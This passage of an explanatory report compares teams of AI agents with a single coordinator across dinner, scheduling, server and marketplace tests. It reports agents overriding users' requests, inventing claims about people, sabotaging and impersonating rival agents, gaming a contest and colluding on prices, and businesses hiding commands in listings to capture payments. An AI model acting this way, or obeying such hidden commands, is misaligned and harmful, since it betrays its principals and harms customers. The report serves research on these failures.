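In one personal assistant scenario, four colleagues order dinner together on a $92 budget. Darius has coeliac disease, and his notes ask the group not to spend the budget on an expensive gluten-free meal for him. Two gluten-free side dishes are enough for him and bring the whole order to $91.90, so nobody has to give anything up. Even so, teams often failed to respect requests like his.

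The failure can happen as follows:

1. Darius's agent reads his notes and sends his request to the agent that will place the order.
2. That agent is in the middle of a turn, and the message waits until the turn ends.
3. The agent places the order in the meantime.
4. The message arrives when it is too late to change anything.

Across the four models tested here, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94–99% of completed runs but had received it in time in only 47–67%. Teams respected the request in 56–68% of the runs where it arrived in time and in 19–36% of the runs where it did not.

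Agents also changed one another's entries. In 65–77% of runs, depending on the model, at least one edit went against the request, for example by removing a dish the user had asked for. One Sonnet 5 run had 519 such edits. In 58% of Opus 5 runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs, an agent stated something about a person that none of its information supported. A language model identified these invented statements, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones. They also did not establish whether the edits and invented statements caused the poor results.

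The researchers tested remedies by repeating runs in which the team had failed. Some runs succeed the second time by luck, so the first row of the table is the baseline.

| Change | Opus 5 runs that now succeeded | Sonnet 5 runs that now succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| The software blocks the order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
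| The same block, plus notes on each person's items and approval by each person's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Written house rules, such as not changing another person's items without permission, helped less. In new runs with the rules, Opus 5 teams respected the request 58% of the time, up from 44% but still far below the coordinator's 88%. More than 90% of edits to other people's items still came before any message from the owner's agent. Some of the gap between teams and coordinators therefore comes from a fault in how messages reach agents, which better software can reduce without merging the agents into one.

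### Who decides what matters most

For the computing budget, the researchers added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own that directed the others. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it only gave advice. Every version beat the team without a lead, by 13 to 57 percentage points. A lead told to rank jobs strictly by value even beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight.

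Here too, the lead and the coordinator had different instructions. The lead's instructions were to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator's ended with "Do your best for everyone." A lead that is the only agent able to change jobs is also effectively a central controller, though the users' agents still decide what to tell it.

In the software release environment, the effect of having a lead can be separated from the effect of knowing the priorities. In the hardest scenario, adding a lead without guidance lowered the Opus 5 team's score from 65% to 38%. When the lead and all the agents knew the release manager's order of priority, and the lead immediately dropped the last change on the list, teams averaged 97% over the three scenarios and scored higher than the coordinators. These tests had only five runs per scenario. Opus 5 agents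 that knew the order did about as well without a lead.

Much of what the teams lacked was a rule for trading off one user's request against another's. Someone with authority over all four programmers had to supply that rule.

### What the coordinator gets for free

The coordinator starts with every user's request, and in the dinner scenario it can also read everybody's private notes, including Darius's medical history. The comparison therefore assumes that people will share all this with one agent. It measures what a group could gain by pooling its information, without counting what its members might lose in privacy. (CalBench, the calendar test, kept each user's information with that user's own agent.)

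Having all the facts is a large advantage even when nobody's interests conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test like the candidate-selection test in the previous section, again with the deciding facts divided among the agents. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of four agents running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models did so 17–36% of the time.

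The simulated users were also honest. Rosa volunteered that her work could wait, which let the coordinator put it last. If she had known that the coordinator ranked jobs by their stated importance, she could have claimed that hers were for Monday's launch too. Rules that reward honesty might prevent such a lie, but the experiments did not include any. As in the meeting example, separate agents would not prevent it either.

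### Whether people would accept a shared agent

A plan that is best for the group can leave some members with nothing. For example, Omar and Rosa would get no finished jobs under the plan that saves all of Nadia's jobs. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent with several principals may help some and harm others, so it must arbitrate between them. Developers mostly train models to serve one user, and the interfaces tested in that paper put everyone's messages into a single user role.

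Omar and Rosa may accept the plan because they work for the same organisation, which could have made the same decision itself. Similarly, patients are used to a receptionist who gives the last slot to whoever is most ill. Many of the scenarios come from settings like these, where using one agent for everybody would not be a big change.

Sharing one agent would be a great change for people on opposite sides of a dispute. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes agents that negotiate phone bills for customers or deal with a company's suppliers. The other party may flatter the agent, pressure it or invent a deadline to get a concession, and the agent has to stay loyal to whoever it represents. A customer who wants a $30 refund would have little reason to trust an agent that also works for the phone company, since every dollar it wins for one costs the other a dollar.

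*MPAC* (2026), a proposed set of rules for communication between different people's agents, distinguishes cases by who has authority over the agents. A single principal can settle any conflict among agents that all answer to it, but nobody can when the agents belong to independent principals with no authority over each other's agents. Those principals could still appoint a coordinator together, but they would first have to agree on how it should weigh their interests and what it may know.

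Paliskara and colleagues simulated all their users, so their results show what may be lost if people refuse this, but not how many real people would agree to it. A group could also compromise by keeping separate agents for private information and giving a coordinator only what it needs for the shared decision.

### Nine jobs and two servers

Sometimes a coordinator would need to know almost nothing about the users. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each agent one job to finish on either of two servers before a deadline. Server A had broken down and recovered, but the outdated status report still showed it as unavailable.

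In a controlled version of the test, two models never tried server A in 1,152 decisions unless the researchers had explained that it might recover. The researchers then showed the agents a record of a successful job there. The nine remaining agents had one decision each. Server A could take six jobs and server B two, so the group could finish up to eight.

With four of the five models, all or nearly all the agents chose server A, and the group finished about six jobs while server B stood idle. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the agents sent most jobs to server B, the smaller one, and finished 4.88 on average. If each agent had chosen server A with a probability of 74%, the group would have finished 7.40 jobs on average.

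The agents had identical information and instructions and could not see one another's choices, so they tended to reach the same answer and crowd onto the same server. Selfishness doesn't explain the crowding, because when everybody else chooses server A, an agent has a two-thirds chance of success there but is certain to succeed at server B. Anthropic also saw agents make the same choice when 18 of 30 that started work on a game at the same moment gave their code branches the same name.

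Telling two of the models that nine agents were competing did not fix the crowding. Giving each agent a different random number, with no explanation, raised the average number of jobs finished from 6.00 to 7.38 with GPT-6.1 Sol and from 4.88 to 7.42 with Gemini. In a further test, GPT-6.1 Sol groups finished an average of only 5.12 jobs when all nine agents received the same number, compared with 7.25 when the numbers were different. Claude Haiku 5.5 did not use the numbers unless it was also given a rule for using them.

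Ezaki and colleagues suggest that a coordinating AI could assign the jobs, though they did not test one. For this task, it would need only the number of jobs and the two capacities. A simple scheduling program could do the same without any information about the users' purposes.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the failures of groups of agents into three kinds:

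- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to cooperate.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

The server agents each had their own job, so by these definitions their failure counts as conflict. But it looks more like miscoordination, because some of them could have moved to server B without hurting anybody. The same is true of Darius's dinner. The agents had different goals in both cases, but the immediate causes were identical reasoning and late messages, which can also cause problems for agents that share a goal.

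Anthropic created a clearer conflict by telling three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own code as somebody else's.

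Anthropic ran this test 120 times with each model. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a speed contest between the languages, and the losers gave way. The agent working in Rust looked for a contest that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win.

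A coordinator with all three instructions would have immediately detected that they conflicted, but it would still have needed either permission to choose the language or someone to choose it.

### Buyers' agents and sellers' agents

In a market, buyers and sellers usually want separate agents because a higher price helps the seller and hurts the buyer. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which customers' agents look for a restaurant or a building contractor, question the businesses' agents and pay for an order. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

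A customer's score is the value of the order minus its price, and the order has no value if it lacks anything the customer requires. Suppose a meal is worth $30 to a customer who insists on outdoor seating. The customer scores 18 by paying $12 at a restaurant that has outdoor seating, and −12 by paying the same price at one that doesn't.

When the search tool gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. The customers' total also fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

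One reason may be that agents tended to accept the first offer. They chose it 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third, so the fastest business typically had a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A restaurant could then gain more from answering quickly than from better food or lower prices. Some models were also easy to manipulate. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, a business could often receive all the payments by hiding commands in its description, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune.

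The study used 2025 models, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses to the agents' mistakes, since each agent was trying to serve its own customer. They compared the results with a calculation that used complete information, not with a coordinator run by a language model, so the study doesn't show whether one agent for all the customers would have done better. The market was also already partly centralized, because one platform handled search, messages and payments.

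Competing sellers are the clearest reason to keep agents apart. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, which cost each of them 10 per unit, and told each to maximize its own profit. If one agent charges 15, another can win its customers by charging 14, so competition should push the price down towards 10. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without direct messages, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

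Replacing these agents with one coordinator would make the problem worse. A coordinator that maximized the shops' total profit would have no competitor to undercut it, and it would earn the shops more than any team of separate agents. But total profit leaves out the costs to customers, who are better off when the shops' agents have conflicting goals and act on them.
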